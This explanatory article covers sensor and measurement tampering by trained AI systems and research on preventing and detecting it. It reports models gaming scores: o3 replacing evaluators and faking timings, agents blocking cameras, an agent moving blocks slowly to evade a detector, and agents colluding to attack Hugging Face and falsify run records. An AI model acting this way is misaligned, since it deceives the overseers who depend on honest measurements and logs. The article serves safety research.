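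A comparison with nearby stations exposed the fraud. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, the tampered station's reading for PM10, a measure of airborne particles, fell by 41 per cent, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14 per cent, from 316 to 361. If the tampered station's reading had risen by the same percentage, it would have reached about 412, almost twice the actual figure. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during an audit that day. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour while readings at the other stations barely changed, perhaps because someone had removed the cotton.

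Officials in another district of Xi'an made the same mistake. Caixin reports that their station showed about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre while other sites in the district showed more than four times as much. To pass the comparison, the officials would have had to coordinate tampering at several stations, as an attacker on a power grid has to coordinate tampering with its meters.

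The court in the first case sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system. The five had not changed any software, but the court treated the sampler as part of the system.

The cost of tampering, k, was some cotton and a trip to the roof, while actually reducing the district's winter smog would have been slow and expensive. The expected punishment was apparently too small to make up the difference. According to Li, the environment ministry admitted in 2018 that repeated tampering showed a lack of effective punishments.

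The officials knew how cotton would change the reading, and they cared what the reading was. It is disputed whether training would give an artificial agent a similar motive.

### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training an agent with reward usually does not make it seek reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot becomes better at recognising rubbish and more inclined to put it away. It may later learn that a person presses a button to deliver the reward, but its training has never rewarded it for thinking about the button. A robot that cares about rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying up.

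Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but humans mostly pursue other things. He also argues that proofs of convergence to the highest-reward policy do not apply to real agents, because those agents never try every action. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly from the rewards received, without a model of the world.

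The cooling plant shows how much depends on whether the agent ever tries to tamper. Suppose it tampers with probability p and otherwise complies, and that k is 1, so tampering scores −8 and compliance −10. If a single parameter θ sets this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a policy gradient method changes θ on average in proportion to

2p(1 − p).

If the agent's probability of tampering is zero, training does not push it towards tampering, however much it would gain. If the probability is 0.01, the push is weak but grows as tampering becomes more frequent. An agent that starts at one in a million needs roughly 9,000 times as many average updates to reach a probability of one half as an agent that starts at one in a hundred. In both cases, occasional accidental tampering is enough to start this process, even if the agent does not want reward.

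Turner accepts that an agent might press the button by chance early in training, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict the effects of pressing it. This is hard to do in a plant where the controller runs fans and pumps near its own sensors from the first day.

Several replies to the essay concern agents that know more about the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects training to favour agents that choose the actions they predict will bring reward, because these would outperform agents that only try to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden adds that this is more plausible if the reward always differs slightly from the task, because an agent could then nearly always gain a little by thinking about how it will be judged. A contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* rejects Turner's thesis even for policy gradients,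 citing meta-learning, in which training produces a network that itself contains a learning process.

Language models are a further complication because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay did not analyse them, and he later accepted that their prior knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought.

The objection is weak for a controller that plans over predicted readings, as the one in the chiller plant did. If one option lowers the reading cheaply, the controller will choose it, whatever habits training has reinforced, because its selection rule favours the cheapest permitted option. In his reply to the essay, Jacob Cannell makes the same point about agents with a model of the world, which he expects to pursue the higher reward unless something else outweighs it.

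### Rewards based on history or belief

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to protect the reward process from increasingly capable agents. They propose two ways of designing the reward so that an agent no longer benefits from input tampering.

A history-based reward depends on everything the agent has done and observed, not just the latest image. In the diamond world, the reward function could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up and one to the right and then stops, which gets the real diamond to the goal. An agent that visited the square with the fake diamonds would get no reward. Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. But designers who already know that way of acting can usually program it directly, so they do not need a learning agent.

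A less strict version could be useful in a plant. If keeping the water within its limit normally takes 10 units of energy an hour, the reward function could exclude any hour in which the reading was within the limit but the chillers used only 7. This would catch the tampering in the table. It would miss tampering that saved only 3 per cent, because ordinary changes in chiller efficiency could explain a saving that small.

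A belief-based reward, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Bill Hibbard, depends on the agent's predictive model of the world instead of the camera image. After covering its lens, an agent with a good model still represents the real diamond as being where it was, because it needs this information to predict what it will see when the lens is clear again. The agent would therefore get no reward for fake diamonds.

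The reward function has to interpret the belief correctly, which is difficult because a model may store it as a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, so an agent that takes this into account may have an incentive to protect its model from retraining. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem with an agent that plans as if its present model will remain in use. They show that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future models, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

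The observations also have to reveal the truth at least some of the time. If a plant's only thermometer has read 2 degrees low since the first day, the model can predict the readings without representing the true temperature. A belief-based reward may remove the incentive to create a false reading, but it does not correct an error that was there from the start.

### Asking about one action while taking another

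Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, leave the agent able to tamper but change the training so that tampering brings no advantage. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor gives the action it was asked about an approval score that takes long-term consequences into account, and training uses this score to adjust that action's probability.

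Suppose the supervisor gives honest cooling an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, but tampering adds 5 to the approval the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so it gets 1 after cooling and 5 after tampering, and it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time receives an average of 3.5 when it asks about cooling and 2.5 when it asks about tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 2.5, so cooling still scores 1 higher.

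The general proof uses the same cancellation. With q for the action in the question, δ(q) for its true approval and c for the false bonus, the average policy gradient update is

E[(δ(q) + c)∇log π(q)] = E[δ(q)∇log π(q)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(q)].

π(q) is the probability of action q, and ∇ indicates how it changes with the agent's parameters. We can separate out the bonus because it depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of q. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one. The average update is therefore the same as without tampering.

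Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can falsify it by pushing a block. The table gives results for their main task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
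| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Training on the true reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on the true reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent probably reflects accidental contact. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that figure. But much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came with approval feedback alone. The approval-trained agents considered only the current step, so they had no incentive to travel to the blocks. Those without decoupling tampered only when they came across blocks on their way to the apples.

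Penalties for tampering can fail because the agent may learn to evade the detector. The detector caught nearly all tampering by an agent trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every question by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises approval only of that action, for example if an agent persuades its supervisor that covering the thermometer is good practice. The bonus then applies only to questions about covering the thermometer, so it no longer cancels out.

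The method also needs accurate approval. In the experiment, this came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. In a cooling plant, an operator would have to judge settings that the controller has not carried out, which requires predicting accurately how warm the water would get. If the operator bases that prediction on a thermometer that reads 2 degrees low, the operator will approve a setting that brings the water to 47 degrees, and decoupling will train the controller to choose it.

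## Trained systems that changed the reading instead of the result

The cooling controller that tampers with its own thermometer is hypothetical, but trained systems have changed their own measurements in simulators and in software. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from joint work with DeepMind, in which people's judgements replaced a programmed reward. A person watched two short clips of a robot and picked the better one, a program worked out a reward function that fit these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to maximise it. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

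The camera worked correctly, like a thermostat in a stream of cold air. But depth is hard to judge in a flat image, so the evaluators could not easily tell whether the gripper was around an object or in front of it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. OpenAI does not report how often the robot only appeared to grasp the object. The case shows that training can lead a system to a position from which an accurate sensor gives the wrong impression, even when nobody has built a way to tamper into the task. Few plant controllers can move relative to their sensors as freely as this gripper could.

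The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner said he had connected it to a neural network that was rewarded for speed and penalized when the bumper sensors registered a collision. The vacuum reportedly learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. The story is plausible, since the reward depended on bumper signals rather than actual collisions. But it is a short first-person account without data, so it is weak evidence about physical controllers.

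### The Camera Dropbox experiment

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a simulated world called Camera Dropbox to study this behaviour. The world is a four-by-four grid containing two boxes, with a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera beyond the bottom right corner points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in.

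The agent earns 1 point for every box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it blocks the camera's view of the other box going in, so the episode continues and the agent can push in the second box for another point.

The camera is an automatic stop, like the probes that should have shut off the pumps at Taum Sauk. The real limit is one box in the hole, but the measured limit counts only boxes the camera sees.

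The researchers judged the agent with a second reward function that it never received. This function gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. Suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20.

| Route | Reward the agent receives | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push one box in | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Block the camera and push both in | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

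The step penalty is too small to discourage the longer route. Even a 50-step episode incurs a penalty of only 0.5 points, half the reward for the second box.

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with value iteration, which calculates the best action for every possible position. They also trained neural network agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method. With both methods, ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that blocked the camera.

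Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates for the neural networks at the end of training.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, the proposed alternative | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath took these figures from data that the original team had released, so they are not an independent replication.

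The experiment is good evidence that an agent will learn to disable a sensor if doing so brings more reward and it gets enough practice. It provides little evidence about how often this would happen in a plant, because the researchers designed the world so that the agent could block the camera and gain reward by doing so, and the networks trained for about a million steps.

### What the short horizon changed

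MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the reward that follows it. MONA counts only the reward at the current step, so by itself it would produce an agent that cannot plan. To make up for this, an overseer adds an approval score that estimates how useful the action is for the rest of the task. The agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises

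rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ the approval.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers first calculated a policy that does the task correctly. They set the approval for each action to the total reward this policy would still earn from the resulting position. An action's score is its immediate reward plus this approval. The intended route is 6 steps long, so a first step towards the goal leaves 5 more and scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. The first step of the detour to the camera might leave 7 and would score −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92, so the agent takes the direct route. Neither score includes the point for the second box, because the agent would earn it many steps later.

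This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as moving a box in front of the camera doesn't look like a useful step towards the goal. A penalty for tampering, by contrast, works only if someone or something detects the tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps the agent took into account, while keeping the approval scores the same. Agents with a long horizon still learned to block the camera, so approval alone did not prevent the blocking. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without any blocking.

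When MONA training started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, the agent unlearned this behaviour in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This suggests that retraining could remove similar behaviour from a plant controller that has already found a way to influence its sensors.

In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera's view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned to block it. An engineer could use this to choose a horizon, but would need to know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

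MONA does not help if tampering takes only one step. Pointing a cold-air outlet at the thermostat lowers the reading almost at once, so it raises the immediate reward. Only a low approval score could discourage the action, and the overseer would have to understand how the outlet was affecting the reading.

The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results a second, fixed model achieved when it completed the task. The agent learned to influence that model, and the unwanted behaviour came back. For a cooling plant, this rules out basing approval on a thermometer reading taken after the controller acts, although that would be the most convenient method.

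### The price of approval

MONA gives up reward by design. In Camera Dropbox, the agent collects one point instead of two, but the second point is for something nobody wants. One of the team's experiments with language models allows a more exact comparison. A model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject them from the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it in 70 per cent of cases. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

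0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The model trained with MONA came close to 0.4. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher, because it learned to pass on the nationality indirectly without setting off an automatic monitor. Here too, getting the extra reward required breaking a rule.

In other tasks, MONA would lose reward that its users want. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. In a building, a controller might learn to cool the rooms at night, when electricity is cheap, to save money the next afternoon. With MONA, it would learn this only if the overseer already counted the later saving when approving the night cooling.

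Good approval may also be hard to obtain. In Camera Dropbox, approval came from a policy calculated with the true reward, which a plant operator does not have. Heath instead used scores from trained classifiers. The best of the resulting agents never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is a likely explanation because these agents trained for at most 3,072 steps. The result does not show whether an agent with imperfect approval would start blocking the camera once it became competent.

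Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to improve monitoring first and to reserve MONA for when they cannot trust a monitor to catch every failure. They do not recommend MONA for current systems.

### Language models that alter their tests

A language model that writes software usually has to pass tests. If it can edit the tests or the program that scores them, it can change the result without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately produced a simple case in which a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked whether each test was correct but not whether the ten tests covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times and code that passed it but failed the researchers' own tests. When trained with MONA instead, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher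 on the researchers' tests.

The same behaviour also occurs in commercial models, outside experiments designed to produce it. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model a range of software and research tasks before its release. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes several ways o3 got high scores without doing the work. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote one that fetched the answer the scoring system had already calculated and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared to take almost no time. In another task, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported success.

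METR counts tampering with the measurement as reward hacking, along with finding a stored answer or exploiting a bug. The rates in the table are therefore upper limits for tampering alone, apart from cases that METR missed. RE-Bench and HCAST are METR's collections of test tasks. The last two rows come from a one-week project, published by BlueDot, that repeated METR's test on one RE-Bench task and used a language model to judge the runs.

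| Model and condition | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| o3, all HCAST tasks | 0.7% of runs |
| o3, one RE-Bench task | every run |
| o3, a task presented as research with real consequences | 14 of 20 attempts |
| o3, BlueDot project, with clearer instructions | no improvement on 10 of 10 |
| o3, BlueDot project, with a warning of disqualification | 3 of 10 |

Reward hacking was over 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, which implies that it occurred in about 30 per cent of RE-Bench runs. METR suggests this is because the model could see the whole scoring program in the RE-Bench tasks. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the cause is uncertain. If METR's suggestion is right, a controller that can read the code of its own safety check could defeat it more easily than one that receives only temperature readings.

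METR counted 14 of 20 attempts because the model's first response described a plan to reward hack, not because it had completed one. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. METR also found that telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. The BlueDot project found that a threat worked better than a request, but it had only ten runs of each.

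The model apparently understood the task. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions did match. Human testers almost never manipulated the scoring, although they were paid for high scores. They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, and occasionally used them.

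These models received no reward from METR's scores. METR takes their behaviour as a sign that they learned to exploit scoring programs in training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. A model might also bring this habit to controlling a physical plant where it had never trained.

### How many cases go unnoticed

In October 2025 METR released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 records of runs by 21 models on 403 tasks. It contains 103 examples in which a model bypassed or ignored a task's constraints unprompted. The share of such examples in the dataset is not the rate at which models do this, because METR looked for suspicious runs and added 1,505 runs in which it had instructed models to misbehave.

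Researchers can use MALT to measure how well a language model spots such behaviour in another model's records. When set to flag 5 per cent of harmless runs, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of the bad ones. Suppose such a monitor checks 10,000 runs, of which 70 are bad, matching the HCAST rate of 0.7 per cent. It would catch 56 to 63 of the bad runs but also flag about 500 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. People can check that many alarms in a research project, but control room staff would soon be tempted to ignore them.

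The laboratories have their own evidence, but outsiders rarely see it directly. In a 2025 pilot, METR wrote a classifier to detect signs of reward hacking in o3's reasoning. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and returned the 15 records with the highest scores and 10 others chosen at random. METR read the flagged records and confirmed that the classifier had found real cases, but could not calculate a rate of reward hacking from records selected this way.

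METR also cites an OpenAI finding that training a model not to exploit a task can lead it to cheat in ways that a monitor is less likely to detect. The agent in the apple-collecting experiment did the same. METR therefore prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fix them, instead of punishing the model. The equivalent in a plant would be to move a thermometer away from the cold-air outlet rather than penalize pointing the outlet at it.

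### Agents that attacked Hugging Face to study a scorer

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent had to exploit a given weakness in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

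OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible, because the given weakness did not allow anyone to break into the target.

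According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce valid flags without breaking into the targets. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to alter the target, the record or the scoring to make a false success look real. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built a check of the run records, and the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

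Some agents successfully tampered with the records, leaving small-scale false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The investigators relied on those transcripts to find out what had happened, as engineers rely on a plant's logs after an accident.

METR describes several limits to its account. Some of the agents' communication was missing from the data, and the investigators left much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The figures also give little indication of how often agents behave this way, because METR studied only those that had used the message board.

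The incident is still stronger evidence than the Camera Dropbox experiment in one respect, because nobody had designed the task to reward tampering. It also shows that a second check does not necessarily stop agents from tampering. They tried to make the flag and the record agree, as an attacker on a power grid has to make several meters agree. A cooling plant can also face an impossible task. On a very hot day, the chillers may be unable to keep the water below its limit, and the controller can then meet the measured limit only by changing the reading.

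But the agents specialized in breaking into computers, and their task called for it. A program that sets chiller temperatures doesn't have those skills or that access.

### The missing evidence from physical plants

None of these studies involves a deployed controller of a physical plant, and the account of the 2021 chiller tests reports no controller that influenced its own sensors. The chiller program came closest by taking advantage of a disagreement between two thermometers, but it had not caused the disagreement.

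One likely reason is that plant controllers have few actions to choose from. The chiller program could choose only among its 12 settings, so it could not move a thermometer, edit a calibration constant or raise the limit. Farquhar and colleagues consider it sensible to confine an agent, such as a data-centre controller, to actions known to be safe. They add that this works only where engineers know which actions are dangerous. A list of permitted settings would still include the cold-air outlet.

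The chiller program also had much less opportunity to experiment than a simulated agent. In its three-month test at each site, it made about 13,000 decisions, of which about 650 were deliberate trials. The Camera Dropbox networks had about a million steps. A controller that runs for years, or that first trains in a detailed simulation of its plant, would have far more chances to discover that its actions can affect its sensors.

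Learned controllers in working plants may have lowered a sensor reading without anyone noticing, because a lowered reading looks like good control in the records. These controllers are also still rare in working plants, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that they would not tamper with their sensors.

The language-model results would become more relevant if operators gave such models access to plant control software. A model that can edit this software could change a calibration constant by editing one line, just as o3 changed its scoring program. Operators could remove most of this risk by keeping the limits, calibration data and logs on a system the model can read but not write to. But the model could still influence the reading through the pumps and fans it controls.

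A test rig could supply some of the missing evidence without endangering a plant. Engineers could place a fan near the controller's thermometer, let the controller run both the fan and the cooling equipment, and measure the water with a second thermometer whose readings the controller never receives. They could then count how often training produces a controller that cools the thermometer but lets the water get too warm.

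## The measurement tampering benchmarks: telling real from faked good readings

A hidden second thermometer would show whether a controller had cooled the water or only the sensor. Without one, an operator has only the readings and a record of the controller's actions. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a set of tests for this situation. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. When all the measurements look good, the paper calls the case a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is bad.

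Suppose a cooling plant has a water temperature limit of 45 degrees, and its three thermometers all read 44. If the water is at 44, this is a real positive. If the water is at 47 and the controller has blown cold air on the thermometers, it is a fake positive. The readings are identical in both cases, so a detector needs other information to tell them apart.

### The guarded diamond

The problem goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through cameras. The system can predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens, the video still shows a diamond. But to predict that video, the system may have to represent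 the theft internally. Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which a model uses but does not report, and eliciting it means getting the model to report it.

A model trained to answer questions about cases that people understand could learn either of two ways of answering, because both fit the training equally well. It could base its answers on whether it represents the diamond as being in the vault, or on its prediction of what a person watching the video would believe. The answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, and people cannot label those cases correctly. More cameras may not solve the problem, because the model can also learn to predict what a person would believe after seeing all of them.

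Roger and colleagues chose the narrower question of whether someone has tampered with the measurements because they think it may be notably easier to answer. One of their reasons is that failed tampering can leave evidence. Suppose a controller tries to falsify three thermometers, with an independent 80 per cent chance of success on each. All three look good in 51 per cent of attempts (0.8³), and another 48 per cent give a mix of good and bad readings. Such a mix suggests tampering, because a controller that fails to cool the water and doesn't tamper usually gets three bad readings.

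Their other reason is that different causes can make all the measurements look good. When the diamond is safe, they look good because it is safe, as in simple cases that people understand. When the diamond is gone, something else has to make them look good, so a model that predicts the measurements might process the two cases differently. Roger and colleagues call this view quite speculative, and they are not confident that reliable detection is always possible.

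### Four datasets without answers

Each example in the benchmark consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the true outcome. The measurements always match the outcome in the trusted set but sometimes differ from it in the untrusted set. The detector never receives the true outcome during training. A split like this could arise when developers first train a system to imitate people, whose actions they understand, and then continue with reinforcement learning, which may produce actions they can no longer follow.

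The simplest dataset represents the vault as a short Python program. A list contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" change the list or the code around it, and the program then makes three measurements: whether the shiniest object in the vault has a shine of 5, whether the hardest has a hardness of 5, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

| What happens | Left in the vault | Shine | Hardness | Description | Type |
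|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | Diamond | good | good | good | Real positive |
| The robber takes the last item | Nothing | bad | bad | bad | Negative |
| The protector adds glass at the end, and the robber takes the last item | Diamond | good | good | good | Real positive |
| The protector puts a hard rock at the front, and the robber takes the last item | Rock | bad | good | bad | Inconsistent |
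| The same, but the protector also makes the shine check return 5 and the description read "Diamond" | Rock | good | good | good | Fake positive |

In the last row, the rock causes a false reading on the hardness check, and two changes to the code cause false readings on the others. The detector receives the program but not its output. Trusted programs use only 29 simple types of action that never lead to tampering, while untrusted programs can also use 76 harder ones.

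Another dataset consists of generated stories in which an AI system has to earn a certain profit by a deadline, and an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines the transactions. Some systems plan to earn the money, and others plan to fake the website, the call and the records. The stories end before anyone carries out the plan, and GPT-4, a language model, then predicts what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be there. To make the task harder, the dataset includes some stories in which an honest system earns its money by hacking, and some in which outsiders try to make a successful system look like a failure.

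In the more convoluted text properties dataset, each example contains a text and a list of conditions, such as "technical content", each with changes to make to the text if it holds. The task is to determine whether the last condition holds. If it does, a language model adds expressions of joy, several predictions and a reference to a film, and three measurements check for these additions. But earlier conditions can trigger similar additions, so all three measurements can be positive even when the last condition does not hold.

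In the function correctness dataset, the measurements are the results of software tests. In one example, a function is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first number instead. It passes both tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, but would give the wrong answer for 1 + 2.

| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted share | Fake positives in training | Fake positives in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
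| Diamond | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 20% | 10% of untrusted examples | 40% |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% of all examples | 13% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% of all examples | 21% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 5% of untrusted examples | 40% |

Roger and colleagues raised the share of fake positives in three of the final tests to measure performance on them more precisely. The shares do not indicate how often real systems tamper.

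### From a predictor to a detector

Most of the techniques start with a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. The model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers from which it makes its predictions. A probe is a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of these numbers. If the embedding represents the diamond's presence, a probe with the right weights can detect it. Those weights are hard to find without knowing when the diamond is really there.

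There are two simple baselines. One trains a model only on the trusted set, in the hope that it learns to recognise the diamond rather than good measurements. The other uses the probability the measurement predictor assigns to all the measurements looking good. This can work if the predictor assigns a lower probability to fake positives than to real ones, but a perfect predictor would assign the same probability to both.

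A slightly more elaborate method keeps the trained predictor unchanged and trains a new probe on trusted data alone. But in that data, "the diamond is there" and "all measurements look good" are always both true or both false, so the probe may learn either one.

Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate trusted examples, which contain no tampering, from untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements, where some look good and others bad. Roger and colleagues then apply the probe to examples in which all the measurements look good. They hope that the predictor represents successful and half-successful tampering similarly. In the diamond table, the probe would learn from programs like the one in the fourth row and should then recognise the one in the fifth.

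Dirtiness probing instead looks for unusual inputs. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones, using only examples with good measurements. The untrusted group includes both real and fake positives, but if the fakes are more unusual, the probe should assign them a higher probability of being untrusted.

Probing after concept erasure, or PACE, removes information about the measurements before it trains the probe. If d is the difference between the average embedding of untrusted examples with all-good measurements and that of the other untrusted examples, and n is d scaled to length 1, each embedding z becomes

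z − ⟨z, n⟩n,

where ⟨z, n⟩ is the size of z's component along n. A probe then learns from the trusted set using what remains.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 if all the measurements will look good, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. Real positives are (1, 1), fake positives are (1, 0) and negatives are (0, 0). If one in five good-looking examples is fake, the average of the good-looking examples is (1, 0.8), and PACE removes the direction of that average. On the axis that remains, real positives lie at 0.16, negatives at 0 and fake positives at −0.62. A probe that learns to rank trusted positives above trusted negatives therefore ranks the fakes lowest.

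In this example, how well PACE works depends on the share of fakes. If half the good-looking examples are fake, real positives move up to 0.45 and the probe is easier to train. If none are fake, real positives and negatives are both at 0, so the probe can't learn to separate them. The diamond dataset experiments fit this pattern, since PACE did better than the other probes when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

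Exclusion fine-tuning changes the training of the predictor itself. A predictor might calculate whether the diamond is there and whether someone has tampered with each measurement, and predict a good measurement if either is true. The method still trains it to predict each measurement separately, but does not train the combined prediction, that all measurements will look good, on the untrusted examples in which they do. This is meant to make the combined prediction depend only on the diamond. That explanation of how the method works is doubtful, because a simpler version that also left out the separate measurements on those examples did equally well.

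### How well the techniques ranked real above fake

Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. If three real positives get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two fakes get 0.6 and 0.3, the real positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, while guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also trained detectors on the true outcomes to estimate the highest score a detector could reach.

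| Dataset | AUROC for predicting that all measurements look good | Techniques that beat the simple baselines | Distance from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.93 | Four | Disputed within the paper |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Probing for evidence of tampering, dirtiness probing, PACE | Large |
| Text properties | 0.75 | Probing for evidence of tampering, dirtiness probing | Large |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | None | Large, although the ceiling was itself low |

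On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. According to the paper's text, no technique came close to the ceiling, but according to its summary table, four did. An AUROC of 0.93 still leaves many errors. If real and fake positives had normally distributed scores with equal spread, a threshold that let through 5 per cent of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real positives.

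An operator also has to choose that threshold without knowing which examples are fake. Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all good-looking diamond examples and treated the lower curve as the fakes. They aimed to let 5 per cent of fakes through, and the two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent. They warn that this may be harder with real data, where different kinds of tampering could produce several clusters of scores.

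On the generated stories, some methods scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked fakes above real positives more often than not. This happened with probes trained on the trusted set. Apparently, some feature that correlated with success in the simple trusted stories correlated with tampering in the harder ones. Reversing the scores would fix this, but only someone who knew the true outcomes would know to do it. An operator who trusted such a detector would tend to approve faked cases and investigate honest ones.

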